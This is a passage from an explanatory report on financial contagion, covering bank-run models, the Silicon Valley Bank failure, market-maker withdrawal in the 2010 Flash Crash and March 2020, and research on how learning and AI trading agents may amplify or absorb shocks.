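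Investors in the model can run even though they are risk-neutral, which means they care only about the average payoff. Anand and colleagues also describe a version in which θ is the probability that the fund's investments return 2 rather than nothing. The average payoff is the same, so risk-neutral investors should behave the same way. A risk-averse investor, however, might leave when θ is 0.6 even if everyone else stayed, because staying would carry a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

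### How private information settles the outcome

A model that allows two outcomes is of limited use for predicting which will occur. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a way to choose between them, known as the theory of global games. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied it to currency attacks in 1998, and Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied it to bank runs in 2005. The method assumes that each investor has a slightly different private estimate of θ, instead of assuming that everyone knows θ exactly.

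Suppose each estimate is wrong by at most 0.01 in either direction. An investor with an estimate below 0.5 leaves, since staying looks like a loss whatever the others do. An investor whose estimate is exactly 0.5 knows that everyone with a lower estimate will leave, but not how many such investors there are. Any number from 0 to 29 is equally likely. Even if everyone with a higher estimate stays, the assets backing each remaining share average 0.874 over those thirty possibilities. Staying therefore pays too little on average, and this investor leaves too. An investor with an estimate slightly above 0.5 can work this out and has the same reason to leave, and so does the next one up.

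The same reasoning also runs down from the top. An investor with an estimate of 0.77 stays whatever the others do. One with a slightly lower estimate knows that everyone above will stay. Even if everyone below leaves, staying pays about 1.3 on average, so this investor stays as well. The two chains of reasoning meet at the estimate where staying pays exactly 1 on average:

0.874 × 2 × θ = 1, so θ = 0.572

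Investors redeem if their estimate of θ is below 0.572 and stay if it is above, so the outcome is no longer ambiguous. When θ is 0.6, nobody runs, although a run would have been possible if everyone had known θ exactly. When θ is 0.55, all 30 investors run, although each would have received 1.1 if they had all stayed.

When θ is below 0.5, withdrawals are justified because the investments are worth more sold than kept. When θ is between 0.5 and 0.572, withdrawals are driven by panic. The fund would have paid everyone more if they had all stayed, and investors leave only because each fears that the others will. A panic withdrawal need not be a miscalculation, since an investor who stayed at θ = 0.55 while the other 29 left would get only 0.72.

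A little bad news can start such a run. When investors' estimates of θ are off by at most 0.01, a fall in θ from 0.59 to 0.56 raises the number who leave from none to all 30. Less precise estimates make the change more gradual. If the errors can be as large as 0.05, about a fifth of the active investors leave even at 0.6, because their estimates happen to be too low, and about seven in ten leave at 0.55.

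The panic range is wider when assets are less liquid. With a liquidation cost of 0.05, the formula of Anand and colleagues puts the cutoff at 0.513, so panic is possible only between 0.5 and 0.513. At a cost of 0.35, the cutoff is 0.607 and the range is about eight times as wide. With no liquidation cost there is no panic range, because one investor's exit costs the others nothing. A fire sale elsewhere in the market can therefore expose a fund to a run by making its assets more expensive to sell, even if what they will eventually pay stays the same.

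The argument for a single cutoff depends on investors having private information. If a public announcement tells everyone the same thing, and everyone knows the others have heard it, both outcomes become possible again. Real depositors have both private and public information, and the public information was unusually important at Silicon Valley Bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits came from technology companies backed by venture capital. The bank had put much of the deposits into long-term securities, whose market value fell as interest rates rose. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees deposits up to $250,000, but 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

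On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and was seeking new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and requested another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023). Regulators closed the bank that day. The first day's withdrawals alone had left it with a cash balance of about minus $1 billion, KSL NewsRadio (2023) reported from a regulatory filing.

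The FDIC later studied individual transactions at Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, which all failed that spring. Depositors whose money was fully insured "generally did not run", according to a summary by Banking Dive. The model would predict this, because insurance pays these depositors whatever the others do, so they have no reason to react to other people's withdrawals.

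The largest depositors were the most likely to run, and a few of them held a large part of the deposits at all three banks, as the Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC releases analysis of 2023 bank failures* (2026) notes. The model leaves this out because its 30 investors are equal. If one investor owned 20 of the 50 shares in the fund with θ at 0.6, that investor's exit alone would bring the others to the tipping point. A bank with concentrated deposits can therefore face a run after only a few people decide to withdraw.

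### The part played by speed and shared information

Investors in the model all choose at once, so it cannot show what difference speed makes. In practice, faster withdrawals leave a bank less time to find cash without selling assets at a loss. An independent review for the Federal Reserve, which published its initial findings in September 2026, listed Silicon Valley Bank's poor preparation for borrowing from the central bank as one cause of its failure, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). A bank that can borrow against its bonds does not have to sell them to pay depositors, which in the model amounts to a lower liquidation cost. Silicon Valley Bank might have arranged to borrow if it had had several weeks, but it had only about a day.

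The role of social media in the run on Silicon Valley Bank is disputed. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review warned that social media can spread concerns about a bank instantly, according to *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, a summary by the law firm Shearman & Sterling. *Twitter poses a risk to the financial system* (Daniel, 2023), published the same month, reported on a study which concluded that Twitter had helped fuel the run. But the 2026 review found no evidence that social media had started the run or made it faster, and found that 96 per cent of the related posts came after failure was inevitable, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026).

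That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. It counts posts, but a few early ones could have mattered a great deal if the right depositors read them. It would also miss phone calls and private messages, which a small group of large depositors may use to warn one another. The figure also depends on when the reviewers judged that failure had become inevitable, which outsiders cannot easily check because the Federal Reserve has not released the full report. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the central bank's current leadership on supervision, called the report an attempt to rewrite history.

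The bank itself announced that it was in trouble, so depositors did not need social media to find out. They all got the same bad news on the same day, and each could assume that the others had seen it. In the model, this kind of information makes a run possible even when private estimates alone would have kept people from withdrawing.

### Was there a panic at all?

The 2026 review found that Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses on its securities exceeded its capital, which absorbs losses before depositors do. The depositors who left may therefore have been right about the bank, in which case self-fulfilling fear isn't needed to explain the run. The aftermath seems to support this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), the FDIC estimates that it absorbed $16.7 billion of losses at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature that uninsured depositors would otherwise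 have borne.

The objection is strong against the idea that a run can happen at any bank at random, but weaker against the cutoff version of the model, in which runs happen only at weak institutions. In that version, the question is whether the bank was so weak that depositors would have lost money even if everyone had stayed (θ below 0.5), or only weak enough that each depositor feared the others would withdraw.

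Losses on bonds make it hard to tell whether a bank is solvent, because their size depends partly on what depositors do. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 93 and owns bonds that pay 2 a year and will repay 100 in five years. If new bonds pay 5 per cent, the old ones would sell for only about 87, so the bank cannot repay everyone today. If depositors stay and accept interest of 1 per cent, the bank earns more than it pays out and can repay them in full when the bonds mature. If they stay but demand 5 per cent, the bank pays out about 13 more than it earns over the five years and cannot repay them all.

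The $16.7 billion is an estimate of losses at two banks after both had failed, so it includes any losses the runs caused. It does not show what depositors would have lost if they had left their money in.

The timing suggests that fear of other depositors withdrawing played some part. According to the review, supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022, a year before the run. Examiners reportedly held back partly because they thought doing nothing was safer for them personally than risking a mistake. The bank weakened over many months, and then depositors tried to withdraw more than $140 billion in two days. The cutoff model predicts this kind of sudden rush when a weak bank becomes slightly weaker. A rush would also follow if the announcement on 8 March had simply revealed to most depositors how large the losses were, so the speed of the run alone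 cannot show how much of it was panic.

Depositors at other regional banks also withdrew money, particularly from banks with many uninsured deposits and long-term securities that had lost value. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. Its depositors had just seen how quickly people like them could withdraw their money, which gave them a reason to do the same even if they had learned nothing new about Signature's assets.

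## Why do buyers and market makers vanish when they are most needed?

A price can collapse with little extra selling if the usual buyers stop buying. Most markets depend on market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell an asset throughout the day, so that sellers do not have to wait for another investor. A market maker might bid 99 for a share and offer to sell it at 101. If one customer sells to the firm and another buys from it a minute later, the firm earns the difference of 2, called the spread. It usually has no view on whether the share is a good investment, but it risks the price falling while it holds the share.

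### The same sale in a full and a thin order book

The table shows the buying side of a small order book, first with every market maker present and then after they have cancelled half their bids at each price. In both cases an investor sells 40 units at whatever price is available.

| Bid price | Units bid, full book | Units sold | Units bid, thin book | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
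| 98 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 97 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 96 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The seller receives an average of 98.5 per unit in the full book and 97.5 in the thin book. The sale lowers the best bid by 2, to 97, in the full book and by 4, to 95, in the thin one. If the market makers had cancelled every bid above 95, the best bid would have dropped by 4 before anyone sold a unit.

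When buyers and market makers withdraw, forced selling also becomes more dangerous, because each sale moves the price further, which raises the loop gain. For the leveraged funds described earlier, doubling the price impact does as much harm as doubling their share of the market, even though they have borrowed no more than before.

### Why a market maker pulls back

A market maker has limited capital, so it caps its inventory, the stock of assets it holds. If the cap is 100 units and a wave of selling has left the firm with 80, it can bid for only 20 more, and it will probably lower its prices to discourage sellers and attract buyers. When selling is one-sided, all the market makers reach their caps at about the same time. In a 2008 model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, they do not keep more room because being present in a market all day is costly. They therefore choose to carry too little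 risk to absorb a rare, large imbalance.

Many firms set the cap as an amount of risk, like the value-at-risk limits described earlier, so they can hold less when prices swing more widely. A buyer already close to its cap must then sell. Firms also program their software to stop trading after an unusual price move or loss so that someone can check the data.

The third danger is a customer who knows more than the market maker. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) credits the classic models of this problem to Copeland and Galai in 1983 and Glosten and Milgrom in 1985. Suppose an asset is worth 100 on average, but news will soon move it to either 95 or 105. One customer in five already knows which. The market maker bids 100 − s and offers to sell at 100 + s. It loses 5 − s on each trade with an informed customer and earns s on average from each of the others, so it breaks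 even when

0.8 × s = 0.2 × (5 − s), which gives s = 1

In general, the break-even s is the share of informed customers multiplied by the size of the price move. If the move doubles to 10, s doubles to 2. If the share of informed customers also rises to half, s rises to 5. But ordinary customers may not accept an s that high. If they accept at most 3, an s above 3 attracts only informed customers, and an s of 3 or less loses more to informed customers than it earns from everyone else. No quote that attracts customers breaks even, so the firm does best to stop quoting.

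### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

All three motives probably played a part on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published joint findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors were already worried about European government debt, and many had pulled back from the market. By early afternoon the value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini had dropped from $6 billion to $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the regulators' findings. This first part of the withdrawal therefore came before the large sale that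 the regulators identified as the main trigger.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. It used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken five hours to sell a similar amount, partly by hand.

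High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades many times a second, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell about 3 per cent. They were also trading with one another. In fourteen seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program set its pace by trading volume, so this activity made it sell faster, even though few of the contracts had reached buyers who would hold them.

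The price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those seconds. By 2:45:28 only $58 million of bids remained, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the E-mini had fallen about 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction set the reopening price.

Prices steadied and then rose. The fund had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery, finishing at 2:51. Since the fund was still selling, the return of buyers must explain much of the rebound. The pause gave them time to assess the market, but the lower price might have drawn some of them back without it, and a single event cannot show how many.

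### Who stopped buying?

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. It sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their behaviour, because traders in this market had no official roles and no duty to keep quoting. Accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions counted as intermediaries. The paper classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and the rest, nearly 200 on an average day, as market makers.

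The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. Between 2:32 and 2:45 on 6 May, long-term investors as a group sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. Most of this excess went to traders who bought the E-mini and sold shares or index funds to offset it, which passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

High-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. The statistical link between their purchases and price changes was about the same as on the previous three days. The slower market makers did change their pattern, and the regulators reported that fewer of them were trading. Yet the market makers held the contracts they had bought until after the pause, whereas the high-frequency traders sold just before it. A firm can therefore keep trading throughout a crash and still give sellers little help if it resells whatever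 it buys within moments.

The study also suggests why slower firms have reason to fear faster ones. On the three earlier days, high-frequency traders accounted for 34 per cent of purchases that accepted a seller's quoted price. Their share was 58 per cent for the last 100 contracts before a price rise and 15 per cent just after it. They were buying from slower traders who had not yet raised their quotes, and who lost money just as they would have by selling to better-informed buyers.

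Kirilenko and colleagues could see from their data who bought and sold, but the data did not include cancelled orders, so they could not tell who withdrew which bids.

### The second collapse, in individual shares

Withdrawal was easier to see in the stock market. As prices fell, the automatic systems of some trading firms shut down. Staff had to assess whether the prices were real, whether their losses and positions were within limits, and whether exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave them with an unwanted position. According to FOW, some firms feared a "cataclysmic event" that they had not heard about. Some firms widened their spreads, some offered to trade less, and others left the market altogether. Firms that returned to manual trading could handle only a few securities.

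For some shares and funds, the only bids left were stub quotes, which market makers had placed at absurd prices to meet a formal duty to quote and never expected to honour. Shares changed hands for as little as a cent and as much as $100,000. The trades at $100,000 happened because sellers' offers had vanished along with buyers' bids, as heavy selling could not have pushed prices up.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Many of these trades came from small investors, including some whose stop-loss orders had triggered. But more than 98 per cent of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 prices.

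### Disagreement over the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, disputed the emphasis on the fund's order. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the fund was selling, and the market had been weak well before the fund started. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but it was right about the timing, because more than half of the bids had already disappeared by then.

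The comparison with volume is less convincing, because volume counts a contract again each time high-frequency traders pass it on. That is how they could trade more than 27,000 contracts and add only about 200 to their holdings. What matters to a large seller is how many contracts other traders are willing to keep, and the order was more than twelve times the 6,000 that intermediaries would hold.

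Researchers and American authorities have identified other possible causes. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argued that the usual trading link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, which would have cut sellers off from buyers in the other market. David Easley and colleagues found signs of unusually one-sided trading, of a kind that harms market makers, in the hours before the crash. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said that these had contributed to the imbalance. He pleaded guilty the following year. These accounts are compatible, because each describes something that could have made buyers scarcer before or during the sale. They differ over how much the selling fund's order would have mattered on a calmer day.

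### The rush for cash in March 2020

Frightened investors normally buy US government bonds, known as Treasuries. They did so at first when the pandemic reached Europe and America in March 2020, but then many wanted cash instead. Bond funds sold Treasuries to meet withdrawals or prepare for them, foreign governments sold to build up dollar reserves, and hedge funds sold as they received margin calls. The yield on the ten-year Treasury, which rises when the price falls, went from about 0.5 per cent on 9 March to about 1.2 per cent on 18 March, while share prices were also falling.

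Treasury dealers already held large inventories, and their risk limits and capital rules left them little room for more. Michael Fleming and Francisco Ruela of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that spreads widened sharply, most of all on the 30-year bond, where they reached several times their usual level. The quantity dealers offered to trade at the best prices fell to roughly the levels of the 2008 financial crisis. Conditions improved only after the Federal Reserve began buying Treasuries, more than $1 trillion of them in about five weeks.

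Hardly anyone doubted that the US government would repay its debts. But an institution that held cash was safer than one that held bonds it might have to sell quickly, and as more institutions chose cash, bonds became harder to sell.

### What learning market makers do

Most research on market makers that learn by trial and error uses simulations. The reward is typically trading profit minus a penalty for holding inventory, so a market maker learns to protect itself from large positions. Unless the designer adds another term, the reward does not include the cost to a seller who finds no bid. The dealers in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt* (2026) learn from a reward with an inventory penalty, in a market that switches between calm and volatile periods. The share of informed customers is the same in both, but the price moves further after each trade in volatile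 periods, so an informed customer costs the dealer more.

Agents can all widen their spreads under stress without any agreement among them. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (2026) analyses a game in which market makers compete for a customer who knows the asset's true value. For a broad family of price distributions, competitive spreads grow in proportion to volatility, as in the example above, so all the makers widen their quotes when volatility rises. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a class of learning algorithms reaches average prices close to the competitive ones. A regulator could mistake this simultaneous widening for collusion.

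Learning agents do not always become more cautious when theory suggests they should. *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information* (Oberle and Berriaud, 2026) describes an experiment in which two to four market makers were trained independently and one was given better information. The informed maker avoided more of the customers who knew where the price was going, which in some cases left more of them to its rivals. The rivals did not widen their average spread in response in any configuration, but shifted their quotes up or down and changed their inventories. The informed maker was also quoting more tightly, so a wider quote would have cost its rivals more in lost business than it saved them in trading losses. Competition can therefore keep spreads from widening. But the experiment varied only one maker's information. If all the makers were under stress at once, there might be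 none left to undercut the others.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) proves that market makers can abruptly stop steadying prices. Its model contains followers, who buy after a rise and sell after a fall, and riders, who profit by trading in the same direction as the followers. Trading against the followers loses money for anyone who pays a fee, so only market makers, who earn the spread, will do it. They steady prices until the riders' capital passes a threshold, and then they all leave at once. Price falls become more persistent after they leave, which makes it unprofitable to return even when the riders' capital drops back to the threshold. For example, if makers who could absorb 30 units of the followers' trades leave when the riders' capital reaches 100, they return only once that capital falls below 70.

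When the push from past price moves is as strong as typical news, runs of falling prices in Aldridge's model last an average of 6.3 periods if followers dominate and 1.2 if traders who oppose them do. Volatility is the same in both cases. These are mathematical results for agents with stated rewards, and the market makers' sharp exit may depend on how alike they are.

Some designers let the agent withdraw from the market. *Robust Market Making* (2025) trains a market maker against simulated adversaries and lets it decide when to quote, because constant quoting can cause losses. The agent must still quote often enough to qualify as a liquidity provider. This kind of rule limits the agent's total time away, but that time could still be concentrated in the minutes when the market most needs liquidity.

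Good results for one agent are also weak evidence about the market around it. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) reports that a learning market maker coped well with changing volatility and order flow, but measured this by the agent's own returns and risk. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) describes market-wide research that found higher volatility, thinner liquidity and slower recovery from shocks when traders used deep reinforcement learning. Those agents chose how much to buy or sell, so the result applies only indirectly to market makers.

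Two recent crash simulators assume that market makers pull back under stress. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026), each market maker cancels its quotes once volatility passes its own threshold, so the makers leave one after another as volatility rises. Their departure is the main source of amplification. The market maker in *CrashGym* (2026) thins its quotes after a shock, by an amount the designers set. Such simulators can show how a withdrawal affects prices, but not whether a learning agent would choose to withdraw.

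No public study has tracked how market makers known to use learning agents behaved in a real crash. Trading records alone would not fill this gap, because they show which account traded but not whether its software followed a fixed rule or one it had learned. Researchers would also need data on cancelled orders, which the E-mini study lacked, and the firms' records of how they trained their agents.

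## When does self-protection absorb a shock, and when does it amplify one?

Firms limit their losses for good reason. Suppose a fund owns assets of 100 and owes 80. Markets become volatile, and a risk rule makes the fund sell 40 near the full price and repay half its debt. If prices then fall by 25 per cent, the fund has 45 and owes 40. It is still solvent, and its leverage is 9, so a lender that allows 10 has no reason to make it sell more. If the fund had ignored the volatility, it would have 75 and owe 80. Its lender would lose 5 and would probably sell the whole 75 at once, in a market that had already fallen. In this case, an early sale of 40 prevents a forced sale of 75.

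Lenders gain from acting early too. In March 2021 Archegos Capital Management, which invested one family's fortune along with borrowed money, could not meet its margin calls. Danielsson's *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem* compares four of its lenders. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs acted almost immediately and mostly avoided losses. Nomura and Credit Suisse held long meetings and lost about $2 billion and $5.5 billion respectively. The comparison may overstate how much lenders as a group gain from speed, because the slower banks had to sell after the faster ones had pushed prices down.

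Loss limits also keep firms from gambling with their lenders' money. Suppose a firm has assets of 92, owes 90 and can take a bet with an even chance of gaining 15 or losing 20. The bet loses 2.5 on average. But the owners can lose only their equity of 2, and a win would raise it to 17, so the bet increases their average equity from 2 to 8.5. If it fails, the lenders get back 72 of their 90. The owners of a firm with assets of 120 and the same debt would refuse the bet, because they would bear the whole loss. A rule that cuts risk while equity is still ample keeps a firm from reaching the point where such bets look attractive. Trading software could also learn to gamble if its training reward ignored losses beyond the firm's own equity.

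### Why the same firm buys after a small shock and sells after a large one

In 1952, A. D. Roy proposed that investors should choose the portfolio least likely to fall below a disaster level. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) adapts this criterion to describe financial firms as maximising profit subject to not going bankrupt.

Suppose a fund holds an asset worth 100, owes 90 and accepts at most a 1 per cent chance that next week's price change will wipe out its equity. Weekly price changes follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 per cent. If the price falls by 1 per cent and the standard deviation stays the same, the fund has equity of 9 and can hold up to 129 of the asset, so it can buy another 30 at the lower price. If the price instead falls by 5 per cent and the standard deviation doubles, the fund has equity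 of 5 and can hold only 36. It must then sell 59, even if it thinks the asset is now cheap.

Danielsson estimates that banks pursue profit on perhaps 999 days in a thousand and survival on the remaining one, and in *AI and stability* expects AI to follow the same pattern. After a modest shock, AI agents would quickly conclude that staying in the market and buying is profitable, and their buying would stop the price from falling further. After a severe shock, each would try to sell before the others. An agent's record of steadying prices on ordinary days is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in a crisis.

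Danielsson and Uthemann's formal model is simpler, because traders can only stay or run. Running pays 0. Staying costs c, for example to finance a position, and brings in a larger amount b if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of traders who run reaches θ, which here represents the system's resilience. A shock lowers θ, and each trader sees the new value with a small private error.

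As in the global-games argument about the fund, a trader at the tipping point considers every share of runners from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ, so staying pays θ × b − c on average. This is zero at the threshold

θ* = c ÷ b

If b is 5 and c is 2, the threshold is 0.4. A shock that lowers resilience from 0.9 to 0.5 causes no crisis, but one that lowers it to 0.35 does.

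More accurate information makes the switch from staying to running more abrupt, but doesn't move the threshold. If traders' errors range up to 0.1 in either direction, 15 per cent of them run when resilience is 0.45 and 65 per cent run when it is 0.35. If AI reduces the largest error to 0.01, nobody runs at 0.45 and everybody runs at 0.35. Better information therefore prevents needless withdrawals from a sound system but makes a run on a weak one larger.

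Agents that use the same data and similar models also have more information in common. Like the public announcements discussed earlier, this shared information can make both calm and a run possible at the same level of resilience. The argument assumes that AI agents interpret shared data alike, which may be truer of some designs than others. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM agents behaved less uniformly than Q-learning agents and were less prone to runs.

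Speed does move the threshold. In the model, a human who tries to leave succeeds with probability p, whereas an AI agent always succeeds. A trader who fails to leave gets the same payoff as one who stayed. If AI agents make up a share μ of traders, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c ÷ b) × [(1 − μ) × p + μ]

If c ÷ b is 0.4 and p is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 when all the traders are human, 0.3 when half are AI agents and 0.4 when all are. A higher threshold means that a crisis can start in a more resilient system. Slow traders unintentionally make the system safer, because the money they fail to withdraw still supports it.

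This result depends on the assumption that AI agents always manage to sell. That is plausible when only a few traders are fast, but if all of them are, they will compete for the same buyers at the same time. If crowding reduced the agents' success rate to 0.5, the threshold would stay at 0.2 however many traders were AI agents.

The model also assumes that traders who run all get the same payoff, even the last to sell in a collapse. Because all traders choose at once, it cannot show how long a crisis lasts. Danielsson and Uthemann predict that crises will unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks, but they infer this from the speed of machines and do not test it in the model.

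### Safer firms that fail together

Firms also protect themselves by spreading their money over many assets. This can make their holdings more alike, so that one shock pushes them all to their loss limits together. Wagner showed in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (2010) that diversification can therefore make a systemic crisis more likely even as it makes each institution less likely to fail.

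*How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) restates Wagner's model with two banks and two independent assets. Each asset's final value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, and a bank fails if its holdings end up below a set level. The table uses the paper's formulas, with the failure level at a fifth of the maximum. At first each bank holds a different asset, and then each moves some of its money into the other bank's asset.

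| Share in the other bank's asset | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that exactly one fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 32.0% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 0% | 8.0% |

An even split makes each bank much safer, but it doubles the chance that both fail, because their holdings are now identical. A bank that cared only about its own survival would choose it. Whether this is good for the economy depends on how much more a joint failure costs than a single one. If it costs eight times as much, the even split has the same expected cost as no diversification, and a 30 per cent share has a lower expected cost than either. The even split is better than no diversification only if the ratio is below eight. Wagner concludes that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low.

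With more assets, banks can diversify without becoming identical. Suppose there are four independent assets of the same kind. If both banks spread their money evenly over all four, each has a 1.7 per cent chance of failing, and they always fail together. If one bank divides its money between two of the assets and the other uses the remaining two, each has an 8 per cent chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is 0.64 per cent. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, study this conflict between minimising each bank's risk of failure and minimising the risk that many banks fail at once.

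Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's probabilities but argue that the danger disappears if banks and regulators measure risk by value-at-risk. In the table's example, the chance that the two banks' combined assets fall below their combined failure level is 8 per cent with either no diversification or an even split. But this calculation lets one bank's surplus cover the other's shortfall, which would happen only if the banks merged or one rescued the other. The objection shows how a common risk measure can miss a danger that still exists.

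Fire sales make overlapping holdings more dangerous. *Systemic risk from investment similarities* gives an example in which two funds each hold three assets and a shock leads one fund to sell everything. The funds lose 67 per cent of their combined value if they share one asset and 75 per cent if they share two, even though they are equally diversified in both cases.

Overlapping holdings alone need not cause a crisis. The Cleveland Fed's *Asset Commonality in US Banks and Financial Stability* (2019) found that shared assets can be a source of systemic risk, but concluded that the danger at the largest American banks was limited, based on their capital and how concentrated their assets were. Four years later, regional banks with similar long-term bonds came under pressure together when interest rates rose. This shows that the danger can differ between groups of banks and change over time,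 but it does not contradict the finding about the largest banks.

### The conditions that decide the outcome

Whether a market absorbs or amplifies a shock depends on the balance between forced sellers and patient buyers, who can buy after a fall and wait for the price to recover. Suppose that for each 1 per cent fall in the price, self-protective rules lead to sales of f per cent of the market and patient buyers purchase g per cent. If each 1 per cent of net selling lowers the price by m per cent, the calculation behind the loop gain becomes

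total fall = shock ÷ [1 − m × (f − g)]

When g is larger than f, the total fall is smaller than the shock. In the earlier example, funds with leverage of 10 held a tenth of the market, so f was 0.9. With m at 0.5 and no patient buyers, a 2 per cent shock became a fall of 3.6 per cent. If patient buyers purchase 0.5 per cent of the market for each 1 per cent fall (g = 0.5), the total fall is 2.5 per cent. If they purchase 1.2 per cent (g = 1.2), the total fall is 1.7 per cent, so the market has absorbed part of the shock even though the funds are still selling.

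The size of the shock matters because many rules do nothing until losses reach a limit, and spare capital determines how large a loss it takes to reach that limit. With a leverage limit of 10, a fund that starts at a leverage of 8 can take a fall of 2.8 per cent before it must sell, compared with 11 per cent for a fund that starts at 5. Capital also matters in the bank-network model in *A dynamic approach merging network theory and credit risk techniques*, where initial losses make further defaults much more likely when banks have too little capital or markets are extremely volatile.

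The best evidence on market share comes from another simulation, in *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (Aymanns, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015). It has a bank that borrows and a fund that does not. The fund tends to buy when the price is below the asset's true value and sell when it is above. Aymanns and colleagues looked for the borrowing rule that led to the smallest extreme losses for a given average leverage.

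When the bank was tiny compared with the fund and outside volatility was strong, the best rule was to cut leverage sharply when volatility rose, as a value-at-risk limit requires. With weaker outside volatility and a bank a tenth of the fund's size, a milder version of this rule did best. When the bank was 27 per cent of the fund's size, the best rule was to keep leverage almost constant. A bank with constant leverage still sells after losses, but it does not sell more just because prices have become volatile. The last two simulations differed only in the bank's size, so they are the clearest evidence that a rule can become harmful as more of the market follows it.

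Selling in response to volatility can create the danger it is meant to avoid. When a large bank followed a value-at-risk rule, the model produced slow booms and sudden crashes, roughly 10 to 15 years apart, even without outside shocks. But the opposite rule, which lets the bank borrow more when volatility rises, was often worse. The bank's purchases raised both prices and volatility, which let it borrow still more. *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2014), which uses an earlier version of the model, suggests that a fixed leverage limit can reduce the cycle if it is low enough.

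The simulated market could also withstand much higher leverage when the bank moved slowly towards its target. Danielsson argues, however, that the first firm to withdraw in a crisis has the best chance of survival. Both can be true, because a firm that leaves first avoids the losses that its sales impose on others.

Price impact, m in the formula, magnifies the effect of forced selling or patient buying, whichever is larger. Unlike the other conditions, it does not determine which is larger. On Hyperliquid in October 2025, for example, price impact was highest late in the evening, when little forced selling was left to magnify.

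### Why buyers may not come in time

Investors looking for bargains often step in during a fire sale, but they have limited money, so they may absorb a small shock yet fail to stop forced selling from amplifying a large one. Suppose the patient buyers in the last example purchase 1.2 per cent of the market for each 1 per cent fall but can afford only 3 per cent in total. A 2 per cent shock still shrinks to a fall of 1.7 per cent. After a 5 per cent shock, however, they run out of money, the forced selling continues, and the total fall is 6.4 per cent. Allowing for the funds' shrinking holdings would reduce that figure, but it would stay above 5 per cent.

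Buyers may also have to sell before the price recovers. Suppose an investor with 10 of its own money borrows 20 and invests all 30 in an asset priced at 90, knowing that the price will be 100 in a year. If the price first falls to 70, the investor's assets are worth 23.3 and its equity is 3.3. If its lender allows it to hold assets worth at most four times its equity, it must sell 10 of them, adding to the selling even though it was right about the asset. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny similarly argued in 1997 that clients may judge fund managers by recent losses and withdraw their money just when bargains are best.

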